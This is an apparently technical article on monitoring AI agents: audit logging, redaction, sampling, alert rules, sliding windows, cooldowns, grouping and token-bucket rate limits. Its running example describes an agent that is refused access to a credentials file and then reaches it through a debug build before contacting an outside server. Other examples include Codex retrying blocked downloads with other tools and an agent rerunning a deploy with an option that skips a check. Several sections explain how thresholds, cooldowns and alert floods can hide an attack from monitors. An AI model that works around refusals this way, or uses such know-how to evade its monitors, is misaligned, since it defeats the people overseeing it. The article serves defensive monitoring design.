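If a logging service charged 50 cents for each gigabyte it received, a year of decisions would cost $73, full content about $510 and raw bodies about $18,400. These sums leave out long-term storage and searching. A bank with a hundred times as many agents would pay a hundred times as much. Srikumar and Nguyen also count the work of processing the records and gathering them from several companies that don't share data. Storage cost is a fair reason to store each piece of content once instead of in every request, but still a poor reason to drop decisions or arguments.

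By default, Claude Code truncates each inline request body at 60 KB, which would keep the request bodies to at most 12 GB a day. The truncation could remove text an investigator needs. Writing the bodies to separate files avoids the limit but brings back the full volume.

### Redacting before the entry is written

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends removing personal information from log entries before storing them, and calls this the only reliable point to do it. Once the information is in the log, every use of the log raises a data protection question.

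The timing matters even more with the append-only storage described in the previous section, because a password written to the log stays there until the retention period ends. The operator can only remove the password before the entry is written.

Redaction software typically removes fields by name, looks for patterns such as the usual beginning of an access token, or uses a model to recognise names and addresses. A pattern will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Removing fields by name can fail when an update adds or renames a field. Claude Code exported prompt text only in an attribute called `prompt` until version 2.1.287 added a copy called `prompt_text`. A company that exports prompts and strips them with a rule for the old name would start storing them after the update, probably without noticing. Anthropic tells operators to include both names in their redaction rules.

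Good redaction shows that something sensitive was there. If the software replaces the password with a label such as "package-server password removed", an investigator can still tell whether the build printed it. The software can also replace a secret with a hash, which lets an investigator see when the same secret appears in two entries. A plain hash is risky for short values because an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. Anthropic gives this reason for not exporting a hash of a company's managed settings by default. Using a secret key to compute the hash prevents anyone without the key from guessing values this way.

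### Keeping some records longer than others

Retention tiers set how long each type of record is kept. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debug logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs.

An operator could apply these periods to the three verbosity levels. With the figures above, the log would hold about 1,020 GB of decisions (seven years), 36 GB of arguments (90 days) and 28 GB of output (14 days). That totals about 1.1 TB, compared with 7.2 TB if the company kept everything for seven years. About five-sixths of the saving comes from deleting output, which is also the most sensitive part.

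Given these figures, 90 days also seems too short a time to keep arguments. Keeping them for seven years would add only about 1 TB, and would make it possible to identify a command or a destination when someone discovers an intrusion late. A 90-day limit could also breach the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act will set for high-risk systems, if the Act's logging requirement covers arguments.

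Srikumar and Nguyen's plan to reserve heavy monitoring for high-stakes uses creates another kind of tier, based on an agent's purpose. An agent that summarises meeting notes would get less attention than one that checks loan applications. But a job description can understate what an agent can do. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent may read sensitive records, and even if a person approves each message before it goes out, the agent could disclose those records by another permitted route. Tiers based on the data and destinations an agent can reach would be safer than tiers based on its purpose.

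### Why sampling can destroy evidence

Sampling means recording only some events, usually chosen at random. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that companies that run agents can learn from network monitoring, where engineers using a protocol called NetFlow may log one packet in 1,000.

Random sampling works well for monitoring performance. Suppose the company with 200,000 tool calls a day keeps a random 1% of them, or 2,000. If 2% of all calls fail, the sample will usually show a failure rate between about 1.4% and 2.6%, which is accurate enough to notice that something has broken. The omitted calls resemble the recorded ones, so losing them does little harm.

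Security evidence is different because a single event may matter. A 1% sample of the build repair would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of its six events, and a one-in-10,000 chance of including both the debug build and the outside connection. Sampled packets still reveal a flood of hostile network traffic because the flood contains so many of them, but an agent can leak a password in one call, which a 1% sample would probably miss.

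Sampling whole runs instead of single events keeps each chosen sequence intact, but the operator still loses 99 of every 100 harmful runs. A better method, called tail sampling, waits until a run ends and keeps it if it was slow or contained an error. It would keep the build repair, because the build failed, but would discard the run in Microsoft's example from the first section, in which an email agent forwarded documents to outsiders without any failed calls.

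Random sampling also makes tampering harder to detect. If the harness numbers every call but the log keeps only 1% of them, a deleted entry leaves the same gap in the numbering as one the sampler skipped. An operator can avoid these problems by recording every decision and sampling only performance measurements or bulky output.

### Raising the level when a rule fires

A compromise is to always record decisions and arguments, and add full content only when something looks wrong. The harness holds the last few minutes of content in a rolling buffer, a temporary store where new content overwrites the oldest. When an alert rule fires, the harness copies the buffer into the log and records everything from then on.

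This would work well for the build repair. The rule fired at 14:03:02, less than a minute after the first refusal, so a ten-minute buffer would hold the developer's request and all the refused attempts. The higher level would then capture the debug output at 14:05:20 and the connection at 14:06:10. Other runs would leave no passwords in the permanent log unless the arguments contained them. The cooldown must not affect what gets recorded, because its purpose is to spare people's attention and recording more doesn't interrupt anyone.

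Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar saving in monitoring software. Anthropic ran a check that needs little computation on all traffic, and ran a heavier analysis only on the small share that the check flagged. This cut the extra computation its safety classifiers required from 23% to about 1%.

Existing products don't always make it easy to change the logging level during a run. Anthropic tells operators to set Claude Code's logging variables before they start the program. An operator who wanted to change the level later would probably have to export full content throughout and have the receiving software discard it unless a rule fires. Any secrets in that content would then leave the developer's machine on every run, even if nobody kept them.

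The scheme also depends on an early alert. If the operator's rule had required five refusals, it would never have fired, and the first sign of trouble might have been a strange login to the package server the next morning. By then new material would have overwritten the buffer many times. The permanent log would still contain `--debug` and the address of the outside server, but not the build's output. Losing that output hardly matters if the agent sent out only a password, because the company would cancel the password anyway. But if the agent had sent out customer records, the company would need to know whose they were and would no longer have the content it needed to find out.

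A longer buffer helps when a problem takes time to notice. The internal agent at Meta exposed data for two hours before anyone caught it. On the assumptions above, two hours of output from all 500 agents would average about 170 MB, and two weeks would take 28 GB, the same as the short retention tier. Storage limits the buffer's length much less than the risk of an intruder finding two weeks of passwords and personal data in it.

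## Alert rules for bursts and escalating behaviour

An operator who keeps full content only when a rule fires needs rules that fire early. Many practitioners prefer fixed rules that a person can read, such as "alert after three refusals within two minutes". Anyone who gets the alert can look up the rule and see which events triggered it. Before turning on a new rule, the operator can also run it over last month's log to see how many alerts it would have sent. Hidden instructions on a web page can't override such a rule, though an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Fixed rules are also fast. In harombe's tests, checking 1,000 events against ten rules took less than half a second.

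People who favour such rules often argue that patterns over time are more informative than single events. The steps of the build repair, for example, look suspicious together, though each has an innocent explanation.

### Four kinds of rule

A single-event rule fires on one matching event. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists a detector for reverse shells, which give someone on another computer control of the machine where the agent runs. Few legitimate tasks need a reverse shell, so a single occurrence justifies an alert.

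A burst rule counts events. One rule on detection.fyi, a public catalogue of detection rules, fires when Microsoft's sign-in protection raises more than two alerts about the same user in a short time. Burst rules can use events that mean little individually, but they ignore their order.

A sequence rule requires certain events in order. Another rule in the catalogue fires when Microsoft raises a sign-in alert about a user's account and the account then tries to register a new device. Travellers set off sign-in alerts and people buy new phones, but an intruder with a stolen account may register a device to keep their access. For the build repair, a sequence rule might look like this:

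```text
In one trace, within 15 minutes:
  1. the harness refuses access to a credentials file
  2. the agent opens a connection to a server that is not on the approved list
```

To apply this rule, the software has to store how far each run has got through the steps, and the log has to record destinations as well as decisions.

Sequence rules suit escalating behaviour, in which an agent moves to riskier actions within a run. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's deploy command failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. A rule for that pattern is easy to write, but a general rule for escalation is much harder because someone has to rank every action by risk. In the build repair, it isn't obvious whether printing the credentials file is riskier than copying it.

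A baseline rule fires when an agent or account departs from its normal behaviour. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious AI Dataset Download* describes a rule that fires when an account accesses a model's dataset but doesn't usually access such files. The rule has a 30-day training period and a 14-day activation period, and its alerts have low severity. Baseline rules can catch attacks that nobody foresaw, but their alerts show only that something unusual happened.

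### How harombe decides whether to alert

harombe builds every rule from the same few settings. Unless the rule's author changes them, the severity is medium, the count threshold is 1, the time window is an hour, the cooldown is five minutes and notifications go to Slack, a workplace chat service. A threshold of 1 makes a single-event rule, and anything higher makes a burst rule.

Suppose an agent asks for a person's approval three times, and the requests expire unanswered at 09:02, 09:20 and 09:31. One of harombe's default rules covers three such timeouts in 30 minutes. When the third timeout reaches the engine, four steps follow:

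1. The engine compares the event's fields with the rule's conditions, all of which must match. A condition can test whether a field equals a value, differs from it, contains it, belongs to a list, or is higher or lower than a number.
2. It counts the matching events in the time window. The three timeouts fall within 29 minutes, so the rule has reached its threshold.
3. It checks whether the same rule has already sent an alert within the cooldown. Here it hasn't.
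4. It creates an alert with medium severity and sends it through the rule's channels, which can include email, Slack and PagerDuty.

The engine repeats this for every enabled rule, so one event can produce several alerts.

Alert conditions are easy to get wrong. A rule that looked for "credentials" in an event's file path field would match the first two refusals in the build repair, when the agent tried to open the file directly. It would probably miss the third, where the path was part of a shell command. A rule that checked only whether the harness refused the call would count all of them.

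These are eight of harombe's ten default rules:

| Rule | Severity | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| `auth_failure_spike` | High | Five authentication failures in an hour |
| `hitl_timeout_spike` | Medium | Three approval timeouts in 30 minutes |
| `tool_execution_error` | Low | Ten tool errors in an hour |
| `high_risk_denied` | Medium | A refused high-risk operation |
| `network_policy_violation` | Medium | An outgoing connection that breaks policy |
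| `anomaly_detected` | High | Unusual behaviour |
| `secret_leak_detected` | Critical | A secret in a tool's output |
| `container_escape_attempt` | Critical | An attempt to break out of the sandbox |

Only the first three describe a count. The other five, and the two that the table leaves out, appear to need a single event.

In the build repair, a single-event rule might have worked better than any burst rule. If harombe's software had recognised the password in the debug output, `secret_leak_detected` would have fired at 14:05:20 with critical severity, 50 seconds before the outside connection. Rules that look for patterns help when no single event is clearly harmful, but a leaked password is clearly harmful on its own.

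harombe's documentation gives no data to support its thresholds. The project reports 65 passing tests, but these check that the engine follows its settings, and can't show that five authentication failures are more worrying than four. The documented settings also include no way to count each agent separately. An engine that watched many agents might therefore treat five agents with one failed login each like one agent with five.

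### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed window divides time into blocks, such as clock minutes, and starts a new count in each. A sliding window always ends at the present, so it moves forward with every event. The choice of window determines whether a rule for three refusals in 60 seconds would catch the build repair.

| Refusal | Count in that clock minute | Count in the previous 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
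| 14:02:05 | 1 | 1 |
| 14:02:31 | 2 | 2 |
| 14:03:02 | 1 | 3, alert |
| 14:03:48 | 2 | 2 |

The first three refusals came within 57 seconds, but the boundary at 14:03:00 split them, so the count in a fixed window never reached three. With a threshold of five an hour, a fixed-window rule could miss eight refusals within a few minutes if four came just before the hour and four just after.

Some products move the window in steps. Google Cloud's *Behavior of metric-based alerting policies* gives the example of a five-minute window that moves forward a minute at a time, so at 1:00 it covers 12:55 to 1:00 and at 1:01 it covers 12:56 to 1:01. Any burst that lasts four minutes or less fits inside one of these windows. Fixed windows need less memory, because the software stores one total instead of the time of each recent event, but at a few refusals an hour the difference is trivial.

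A sliding window can still miss slow, steady attempts. ai-tool-guard's *Complete Audit Trail*, a guide to a package that checks agents' tool calls, includes sample code that alerts after three refusals in 60 seconds within one session. If the package refused a call exactly every 30 seconds, the agent could be refused 120 times an hour without an alert. When the third refusal arrives, the first is 60 seconds old and the code has just dropped it. A second rule with a longer window would catch this pattern.

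### What vendors count as repeated refusals

Limits for coding agents are often set in actions instead of minutes. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second model that reviews Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox. Codex has to stop after the second model refuses a set number of requests. Google and Microsoft monitor agents' accounts for failed access attempts.

| System | What it counts | Threshold | What happens |
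|---|---|---|---|
| ai-tool-guard's sample code | Refusals in a session | 3 in 60 seconds | Sends an alert |
| Codex | Refusals in a turn | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Stops the turn with a warning |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Refusals in a session | 3 in a row, or 20 in total | Asks the user about further actions |
| Google Cloud | Permission errors by an agent's account | Not published | Reports a finding with medium severity |
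| Microsoft Entra | Failed access to resources the agent isn't authorised to use | Not published | Adds to the agent's risk |

An agent can't get round the limits in Codex or Claude Code by waiting. In Codex, any outcome other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals, so an agent that mixes forbidden requests with acceptable ones may trigger only the limit of ten refusals in 50 requests. Claude Code's limit of 20 total refusals applies to the whole session, and the count resets only when the agent reaches that limit. Anthropic doesn't let operators change either of Claude Code's two thresholds.

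When Claude Code reaches a threshold in an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, it still refuses the action but lets the agent continue. If the developer had started the build repair as an overnight job, the threshold wouldn't have stopped it, and the operator would have needed a separate alert rule.

Both companies also give reasons to doubt that repeated refusals signal danger. Anthropic says they usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. An agent that tries something else after a refusal may therefore be doing exactly what the harness told it to do. The danger is that it tries to reach the forbidden result by another route, which a simple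 counter can't detect.

Google's detector partly addresses this by reporting an agent's account when it repeatedly causes permission errors while attempting changes across several services. It should catch an agent that tries many services to see which it can access, but not one that keeps retrying a single operation. The build repair would not match, since all four refusals concerned one file.

The vendors mostly give higher severities to completed harm than to odd behaviour. Google Cloud rates a port scan, in which an agent probes for open network services, as low by default, and rates copying the company's data to an outside database table as high. Exceptions include a low rating for some exports of company data to outside storage. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* gives a low severity to an application that uses a tool in an unexpected way and a high one to an agent that sends a user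 a known malicious link. It also has two medium-severity alerts for attempts to run up a company's AI bill, one for large numbers of identical requests and one for traffic that doesn't fit past use.

None of these products replaces the operator's own log. Google's runtime detectors, for example, analyse the activity of an agent's programs in memory and discard the data unless they find an incident.

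Operators also need to check whether a vendor's rules are still active. Microsoft warned customers of Agent 365, its product for managing agents, that their rules for blocking agents' actions would stop blocking on 1 July 2026 until they redefined them under a new policy. In November, Scalzi (2026) told readers of *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* to expect a default rule in audit mode, which doesn't block anything, and recommended adding one that does.

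### How many alerts a threshold produces

Suppose the harness refuses two harmless actions an hour by each agent, on average, and the refusals arrive independently. The number of refusals in an hour then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* refusals is

P(*k*) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / *k*!

The probability of four or fewer refusals in an hour is e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 7e⁻², or about 94.7%, so about 5.3% of hours have five or more. A company with 500 agents has 12,000 agent-hours a day, so a rule that needs five refusals in a clock hour would send about 630 false alerts a day, or more than one every two and a half minutes.

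A sliding window would send even more alerts, because it also catches groups of refusals that run from one clock hour into the next. An agent's count for the previous hour would rise from four to five about 0.18 times an hour (2 × P(4)), or about 2,170 times a day across the company.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, because an agent that meets a refusal often tries again within seconds. Suppose each agent still averages two refusals an hour, but they come in groups of five retries, with one group every two and a half hours on average. If every group falls within a single clock hour, the daily totals change as follows:

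| Refusals needed in a clock hour | Alerts a day if refusals are independent | Alerts a day if they come in fives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,880 | 3,960 |
| 5 | 630 | 3,960 |
| 8 | 13 | 740 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 740 |

An operator who relied on the first calculation might set the threshold at eight, expecting 13 alerts a day, and get 740. Raising the threshold from three to five wouldn't reduce the number of alerts, because every group of retries would still reach it. Shortening the window wouldn't help much either, because retries come so close together.

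Operators should therefore test a proposed threshold on their own logs instead of relying on a formula. They can also count repeated attempts on the same target as one. On the figures above, a rule that required three different blocked targets in a clock hour would fire in 0.8% of agent-hours, or about 95 times a day. But it would miss the build repair, where the agent was refused four times in quick succession on the same credentials file, which looks just like the harmless retries that the operator wants to ignore.

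### Harmless agents that look like intruders

Fixed rules of this kind assume that persistence is a sign of a human intruder. Security staff have long treated it as one because an ordinary program that fails usually stops or repeats the same command, while a person looks for another way in, but AI agents also look for another way when they fail.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* gives the best evidence of this problem. The security company took seven days of data in June 2026 from its protection software on customers' Windows computers, and selected the rules that AI agents had triggered. It grouped them by tactic using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and counted the machines affected. Among rules that block an action, 56.2% of matches concerned access to credentials and 28.8% concerned running programs or commands. Among rules that only record, 38.5%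 of matches concerned evading detection and 34.0% concerned "command and control", the methods attackers use to communicate with a computer they have taken over.

Much of this activity had an ordinary explanation. GStack, an add-on that lets coding agents operate a web browser, decrypted the browser's saved credentials in order to work. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks it was right to block it, because thieves also decrypt saved credentials. Another rule, more than five years old, detected a way of disguising commands in PowerShell, a Windows shell. It also flagged agents' commands that happened to be formatted similarly, so Sophos narrowed the rule.

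OpenAI's Codex once tried to download a Python installer from python.org, the language's official website. It used certutil, a Windows certificate-management tool that attackers often use to download files.

| Time | Codex's attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | Download with certutil | Blocked |
| 06:47:36 | The same download to a different location | Blocked |
| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with certutil | Blocked |
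| 06:57:47 | The same download with another Windows tool, bitsadmin | Blocked |

The last few attempts would have triggered a rule for three refusals in 60 seconds. A sequence rule for an agent that tries another tool after being blocked would also have fired. Codex's own limit might not have helped, because it counts refusals by OpenAI's reviewer, not blocks by a separate security product.

Sophos's figures don't show how often such false alarms happen, because the company doesn't say how many machines ran agents or how many harmless runs matched no rule. Credential rules caused 56.2% of the blocks, but that could be true whether one agent run in ten was blocked or one in ten thousand. Sophos also couldn't always establish what an agent was doing. For example, it couldn't confirm why Cursor, another coding agent, tried to add a script to the folder of programs that start with Windows. Sophos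 calls the analysis a first pass and says the change in customers' data is "not large yet". Even so, the Codex run shows that persistence alone doesn't identify an intruder.

### Outcomes, context and baselines

One answer is to alert on what the agent achieved instead of how persistently it tried. A rule might fire when a secret leaves the company or when an agent installs a program that survives a restart. Sophos wants some rules to keep firing on agents because actions such as decrypting saved passwords are risky whoever does them.

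A case from July 2026 shows the uses and limits of outcome rules. Elastic, a security company, investigated a Mac on which Claude Code had logged in to a web page through a free tunnelling service. The agent had also opened a tunnel that made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet, and installed startup items to keep the connection alive. The Mac had been producing alerts for three days, many about ordinary programs that the agent had started. Elastic recommends using the number of such programs only as context, and keeping alerts for exposed credentials, tunnels and startup items at high severity. Elastic still couldn't tell whether someone was managing their own dashboard remotely or doing something worse. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so its analysts had to reconstruct the session. Outcome rules also fire late, often after the harm has begun.

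Rules can instead depend on which agent acted and what its task was. Installing Python from its official website is reasonable for a coding agent that needs Python, so a rule could give Codex's attempts a low severity. The same download by an agent that answers customers' emails would deserve more attention. One Google Cloud detector already does something similar. When an agent's account looks up its own permissions, the finding has low severity if the account was allowed to make the request and high severity if it wasn't.

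But software outside the harness may not have information about the task. Using context can also create exemptions that are too broad. Elastic warns against automatically closing alerts just because a trusted coding agent started the program. If an attacker took over that agent, the attacker's alerts would be closed too. Some context should raise an alert's severity, such as the option that let Claude Code skip its permission prompts in one of Sophos's examples.

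With per-agent baselines, nobody has to decide in advance what each agent should do. Exabeam's *AI Agents Are the New Detection Problem Nobody Designed For* argues that fixed rules cover short periods and can't reliably detect when an agent does something for the first time. Exabeam sells software that builds such baselines, but the point is sound, because a rule with a one-hour window can't distinguish a server that an agent contacts every Monday from one it has never contacted.

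Microsoft builds such baselines for agents with accounts in Entra, its identity service, and flags an agent that accesses resources it doesn't usually use or signs in more often than normal. These checks all run after the event, so they may not interrupt an agent that leaks a password within minutes.

The largest example comes from Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform runs agents that customers design. ai-era's *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* summarises a March 2026 talk by two members of Salesforce's security team. The platform has more than 12,000 active agents a day and receives about 1.8 million prompts. Salesforce can't read the prompts because they are customers' data, so its software monitors actions instead, such as how often an agent queries a database and whether it reads fields that agents rarely use. The software compares each session with the normal behaviour of the user, the agent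 and the customer's organisation, and combines the results. The team also tried scoring each query's complexity, but dropped this because agents write the queries, so complexity reflects the agent's design more than anyone's intentions.

The system produces fewer than 30 alerts a day, well below the 630 from 500 agents in the calculation above. The low total doesn't show that the alerts are accurate, because the team adjusts its detection to keep the number manageable and had not finished checking how many past alerts were correct. The total could also be low because the system misses attacks. New agents cause extra false alarms for about their first 14 days, and alerts arrive 12 to 24 hours after the activity. In the build repair, the operator would have learned of the outside connection the next morning at the earliest, while the three-refusal rule fired before the password was printed.

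## Cooldowns, grouping and alert rate limits

Salesforce keeps its alert total low partly by changing what its software detects. An operator can also leave the rules unchanged and hold back some of the alerts they produce. Besides cooldowns, operators can use grouping, which combines related alerts into one notification, and rate limits, which cap the number of notifications in a given time regardless of which rules produced them.

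People who favour holding alerts back argue that repeats rarely add new information. *Alertmanager*, the guide to the program that sends alerts for the open-source monitoring system Prometheus, describes a network fault that cuts off hundreds of copies of a service from their database. Each copy sets off an alert, but the person on duty wants one page and a list of the affected copies. Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives* makes the same argument about intruders. If a compromised computer triggers a rule 30 times in an hour, analysts only need to know about the first alert.

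Repeated alerts also make other alerts easier to miss. According to a column in SC Media, the retailer Target's security software detected malware stealing customers' card data in 2013 and alerted the security team, which overlooked the alerts among many false ones. SafeAI's *Alerting & Observability*, the manual for a toolkit that monitors agents, advises operators to send alerts only for high-priority policies and write milder events to a file.

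Suppressing repeated alerts can hide a new attack, because an apparent repeat may not be one. Elastic's 30 alerts could come from one persistent intruder or from two. Mate Security, a vendor, warns that every adjustment to an alert rule creates a small vulnerability. In its example, an engineer exempts an employee's trip to Tokyo from a rule about unusual locations. Three months later, an intruder in Tokyo uses the employee's stolen login, and the exemption still applies. This is a stronger argument against permanent exemptions than against cooldowns, which expire on their own. But an attack as fast as the build repair can start and finish within even a five-minute cooldown.

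### Fixed and renewed cooldowns

A fixed cooldown starts when an alert goes out and ends a set time later. In the pseudocode below, the key determines which alerts count as the same, and `quiet_until` starts at zero for every key.

```text
Fixed cooldown
when a rule matches at time t with key k:
    if t >= quiet_until[k]:
        send an alert
        quiet_until[k] = t + 300
    else:
        record the match as suppressed
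```

In harombe, setting the cooldown to 0 turns it off. Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts* describes a similar mechanism, in which the window starts at the first matching event and the software adds later matches to the existing alert.

A rule with a 300-second cooldown can still send 288 alerts a day if it keeps matching, because a day has 86,400 seconds and 86,400 / 300 = 288. If each of 500 agents has its own cooldown, the same rule can send up to 500 × 288 = 144,000 alerts a day.

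A renewed cooldown restarts with every match, including the suppressed ones:

```text
Renewed cooldown
when a rule matches at time t with key k:
    if t >= quiet_until[k]:
        send an alert
    else:
        record the match as suppressed
    quiet_until[k] = t + 300
```

Only the position of the last line differs, but it greatly changes the number of alerts during a steady attack. Suppose the cooldown is five minutes and an agent attempts a forbidden action every four minutes from 09:00 to 17:00, for a total of 121 attempts. The fixed cooldown suppresses every second attempt and sends 61 alerts. The renewed cooldown sends one alert at 09:00 and no others, because each new attempt comes before the five minutes are up.

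Renewal is useful because the person on duty can tell from the next alert that the activity stopped for at least five minutes and then started again. An operator who wants that information should also set a maximum silence, for example an hour, after which the rule alerts again even if the matches never stopped.

### What makes two alerts the same

The key is the set of fields that must match for the software to treat two alerts as the same. In this timeline, two agents trigger a rule with a fixed 300-second cooldown.

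| Time | What happens | Key is the rule | Key is the rule and the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A triggers the rule | Alert | Alert |
| 10:02 | Agent A triggers it again | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| 10:03 | Agent B triggers it | Suppressed | Alert |
| 10:06 | Agent A triggers it again | Alert | Alert |

If the key is the rule alone, the software never sends agent B's alert, because B triggered the rule only once and the software doesn't go back to that match when the cooldown ends at 10:05. The alert at 10:06 concerns agent A again, so the person on duty may conclude that A is the only problem.

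Products differ in the keys they allow. Microsoft's *Create a custom analytics rule from scratch* describes a setting in Sentinel, Microsoft's product for searching security logs, that stops a rule from running for up to 24 hours after it alerts, so the key is always the rule alone. Elastic lets customers build a key from several fields, such as the computer's name or network address, up to a limit of three or five depending on the edition. Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic, can track matches by source address, destination address, both together, rule or connection. Agents that run on the same server usually share a source address, so a limit tracked by source would treat them as one.

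The previous section's example shows how much the key matters. There, 500 agents each produced a group of harmless retries every two and a half hours on average, or 4,800 groups a day. If a rule matches once for each group and the groups arrive independently, a 300-second cooldown gives these daily totals:

| Key | Alerts with a fixed cooldown | Alerts with a renewed cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and agent | 4,600 | 4,600 |
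| Rule alone | 270 | 0.0003 |

A cooldown barely reduces alerts when its key includes the agent, because the same agent rarely produces two groups within five minutes. If the key is the rule alone and the cooldown is fixed, each alert suppresses about 17 later matches, nearly all from other agents. If every match restarts the cooldown, the rule produces about one alert in ten years, because a new alert requires 300 seconds without a match. Matches arrive every 18 seconds on average, so the chance of a gap that long after a given match is e^(−300/18), or about 6 in 100 million.

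A key can also be too narrow. If it includes the file path, an agent that tries 200 files can produce 200 alerts. Whoever controls the agent's instructions can influence which paths it tries, and therefore how many alerts the rule sends.

Missing fields can cause a key to group unrelated events without anyone noticing. Suppose the key includes the person who started the task, which many organisations can't establish. Elastic can either group all events without a name, which would merge events from unrelated agents, or create a separate alert for each event, which could produce a flood. Separate alerts are safer for security rules, because a flood at least shows the operator that something is wrong with the key.

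### Grouping with a waiting time

Grouping can keep agent B visible without a separate notification for every agent. The software waits briefly for related alerts and lists them in one notification. According to Prometheus' *Configuration*, Alertmanager by default waits 30 seconds before the first notification, five minutes between later checks, and four hours before repeating a notification about an unchanged group.

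```text
Grouping
when an alert arrives with group key g:
    add it to group g
    if g is new:
        set g's timer to 30 seconds

when g's timer ends:
    if this is the first time, or alerts have started or ended:
        send one notification for the group
    else if 4 hours have passed since the last notification:
        send it again
    set g's timer to 5 minutes
```

In the example with 4,800 matches a day, grouping by rule would send the operator about one notification every five minutes, each listing around 17 agents. This would interrupt the operator as often as the fixed cooldown did, but the notifications would name every agent.

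The five-minute interval can delay a serious alert. Suppose the operator of the build repair has a second rule that detects passwords in output and uses Alertmanager's default times. The delay to a password alert then depends on whether the group key includes severity.

| Time | What happens | One group for the whole run | Separate group for each severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:02 | The refusal rule fires (high) | Waits | Waits |
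| 14:03:32 | The 30-second wait ends | First notification | First notification |
| 14:05:20 | The password rule fires (critical) | Joins the existing group | Starts a new group |
| 14:05:50 | The new group's wait ends | Nothing | Critical notification |
| 14:06:10 | The agent opens the outside connection | Nothing | Nothing |
| 14:08:32 | The five-minute interval ends | Critical alert goes out | No new alert |

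The critical alert goes out more than two minutes after the connection opens if all the alerts share one group, but 20 seconds before it opens if the grouping key includes severity. An operator can get the alert out another 30 seconds earlier by sending critical alerts through a route with no initial wait.

Alertmanager also sends nothing about an alert that resolves during the first wait. This prevents notifications about a service that fails and recovers within seconds, but a password leak still needs attention after 30 seconds. Operators who use Alertmanager for agents therefore have to keep alerts about single events active long enough to be sent.

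Sentinel can group alerts into incidents, the cases that analysts work on. If a customer turns this on, an incident by default takes in alerts for up to five hours after the first one. Microsoft recommends grouping alerts only when they share every entity the customer has defined, such as the user and the computer. A customer can also put all of a rule's alerts into one incident, which would mix agents A and B but still list them both.

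Alertmanager can also mute some alerts while another is active, a feature called inhibition. For example, an alert that a cluster of computers is unreachable can mute the alerts about each service in it. To limit the muting to the affected cluster, the operator lists the labels whose values must match in both alerts. Alertmanager treats a missing label as an empty value, so two alerts that both lack all the listed labels count as a match. If the active alert has no agent label, a rule meant to mute one agent's alerts could mute every alert of that type that also lacks the label.

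### Thresholds combined with limits

Suricata combines a burst rule and a limit on repeat alerts in one setting. A rule in Suricata's *Thresholding Keywords* sends an alert after five rejected internet-telephony requests, but at most one alert every six minutes.

```text
Threshold and limit
when a rule matches at time t with key k:
    if k has no current period, or that period has ended:
        start a 360-second period for k
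        count[k] = 0
    count[k] = count[k] + 1
    if count[k] == 5:
        send an alert
```

The combined setting is one of four. If a rule matches 12 times within one period, they give these results:

| Setting | Values | Matches that produce an alert |
|---|---|---|
| `threshold` | Count of 5 | 5th and 10th |
| `limit` | Count of 5 | 1st to 5th |
| `both` | Count of 5 | 5th |
| `backoff` | Count of 1, multiplier of 2 | 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th |

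`both` sends the fewest alerts here, but it treats five matches and 5,000 the same. `backoff` suits a long attack because alerts become less frequent but don't stop, and each one shows that the total has doubled. An agent refused 1,000 times would produce ten alerts. Suricata offers this setting only for matches within a single network connection, but alerting software for agents could apply the same method to a run.

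With any of the four settings, Suricata still drops every packet that matches a drop rule, including packets that produce no alert. Sentinel's pause, however, stops the rule from searching. If a rule looks back one hour each time it runs and pauses for 24 hours after an alert, it never examines about 23 hours of records.

### Token buckets

A cooldown applies to one key at a time, so alerts from hundreds of keys can still overwhelm a person. An alert rate limit applies to all keys together, usually through a token bucket. In the one Trickle Labs describes for Slack messages, the bucket starts full, each message uses one token, and the bucket refills at a steady rate.

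```text
Token bucket
tokens = 5
every 20 minutes:
    tokens = min(5, tokens + 1)
when a notification is ready:
    if tokens >= 1:
        tokens = tokens - 1
        send it
    else:
        record it as suppressed
```

With these settings, the operator can get five notifications at once, and at most 5 + 72 = 77 in the first day. The bucket allows a short burst, unlike a fixed limit of one notification every 20 minutes.

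Some products set the limit far above what a person can read. Falco, an open-source program that detects suspicious activity on computers, gives the example of one notification a second, or 86,400 a day, after an initial burst of up to 1,000. A limit that high protects the systems that receive the alerts. Falco has left its limit off by default since version 0.33.

### How minor alerts can hide a serious one

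All these mechanisms can help an attacker who sets off minor alerts before doing something serious. The attacker only needs a way to trigger the alert rules, not access to the alerting software. Accidental floods of alerts, such as those from the harmless retries, hide real attacks just as well.

The token bucket above regains three tokens an hour, but the harmless retries produce 200 matches an hour. If all alerts share the bucket, a critical alert that arrives at a random moment has about a 1.5% chance of being sent. The operator would still get about 72 notifications a day, so the alert system would seem to be working.

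Alertmanager has an optional limit on the number of active alerts with the same name. When it reaches the limit, it drops new alerts with that name but keeps processing updates to existing ones. An attacker who reached the limit with minor incidents would therefore block a later, more serious alert with the same name.

Large groups can lose information too. Alertmanager can send grouped alerts to incident.io, an incident management service, but if the message exceeds the service's 512 KB limit, Alertmanager removes every alert except the first. In Sentinel, a rule that creates a separate alert for each event can create at most 150 per run. The first 149 events get their own alerts, and the last alert summarises the entire set. Sentinel's method is better because the 200th event is at least included in the summary, though an analyst has to open the summary to find it.

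### Testing the safeguards

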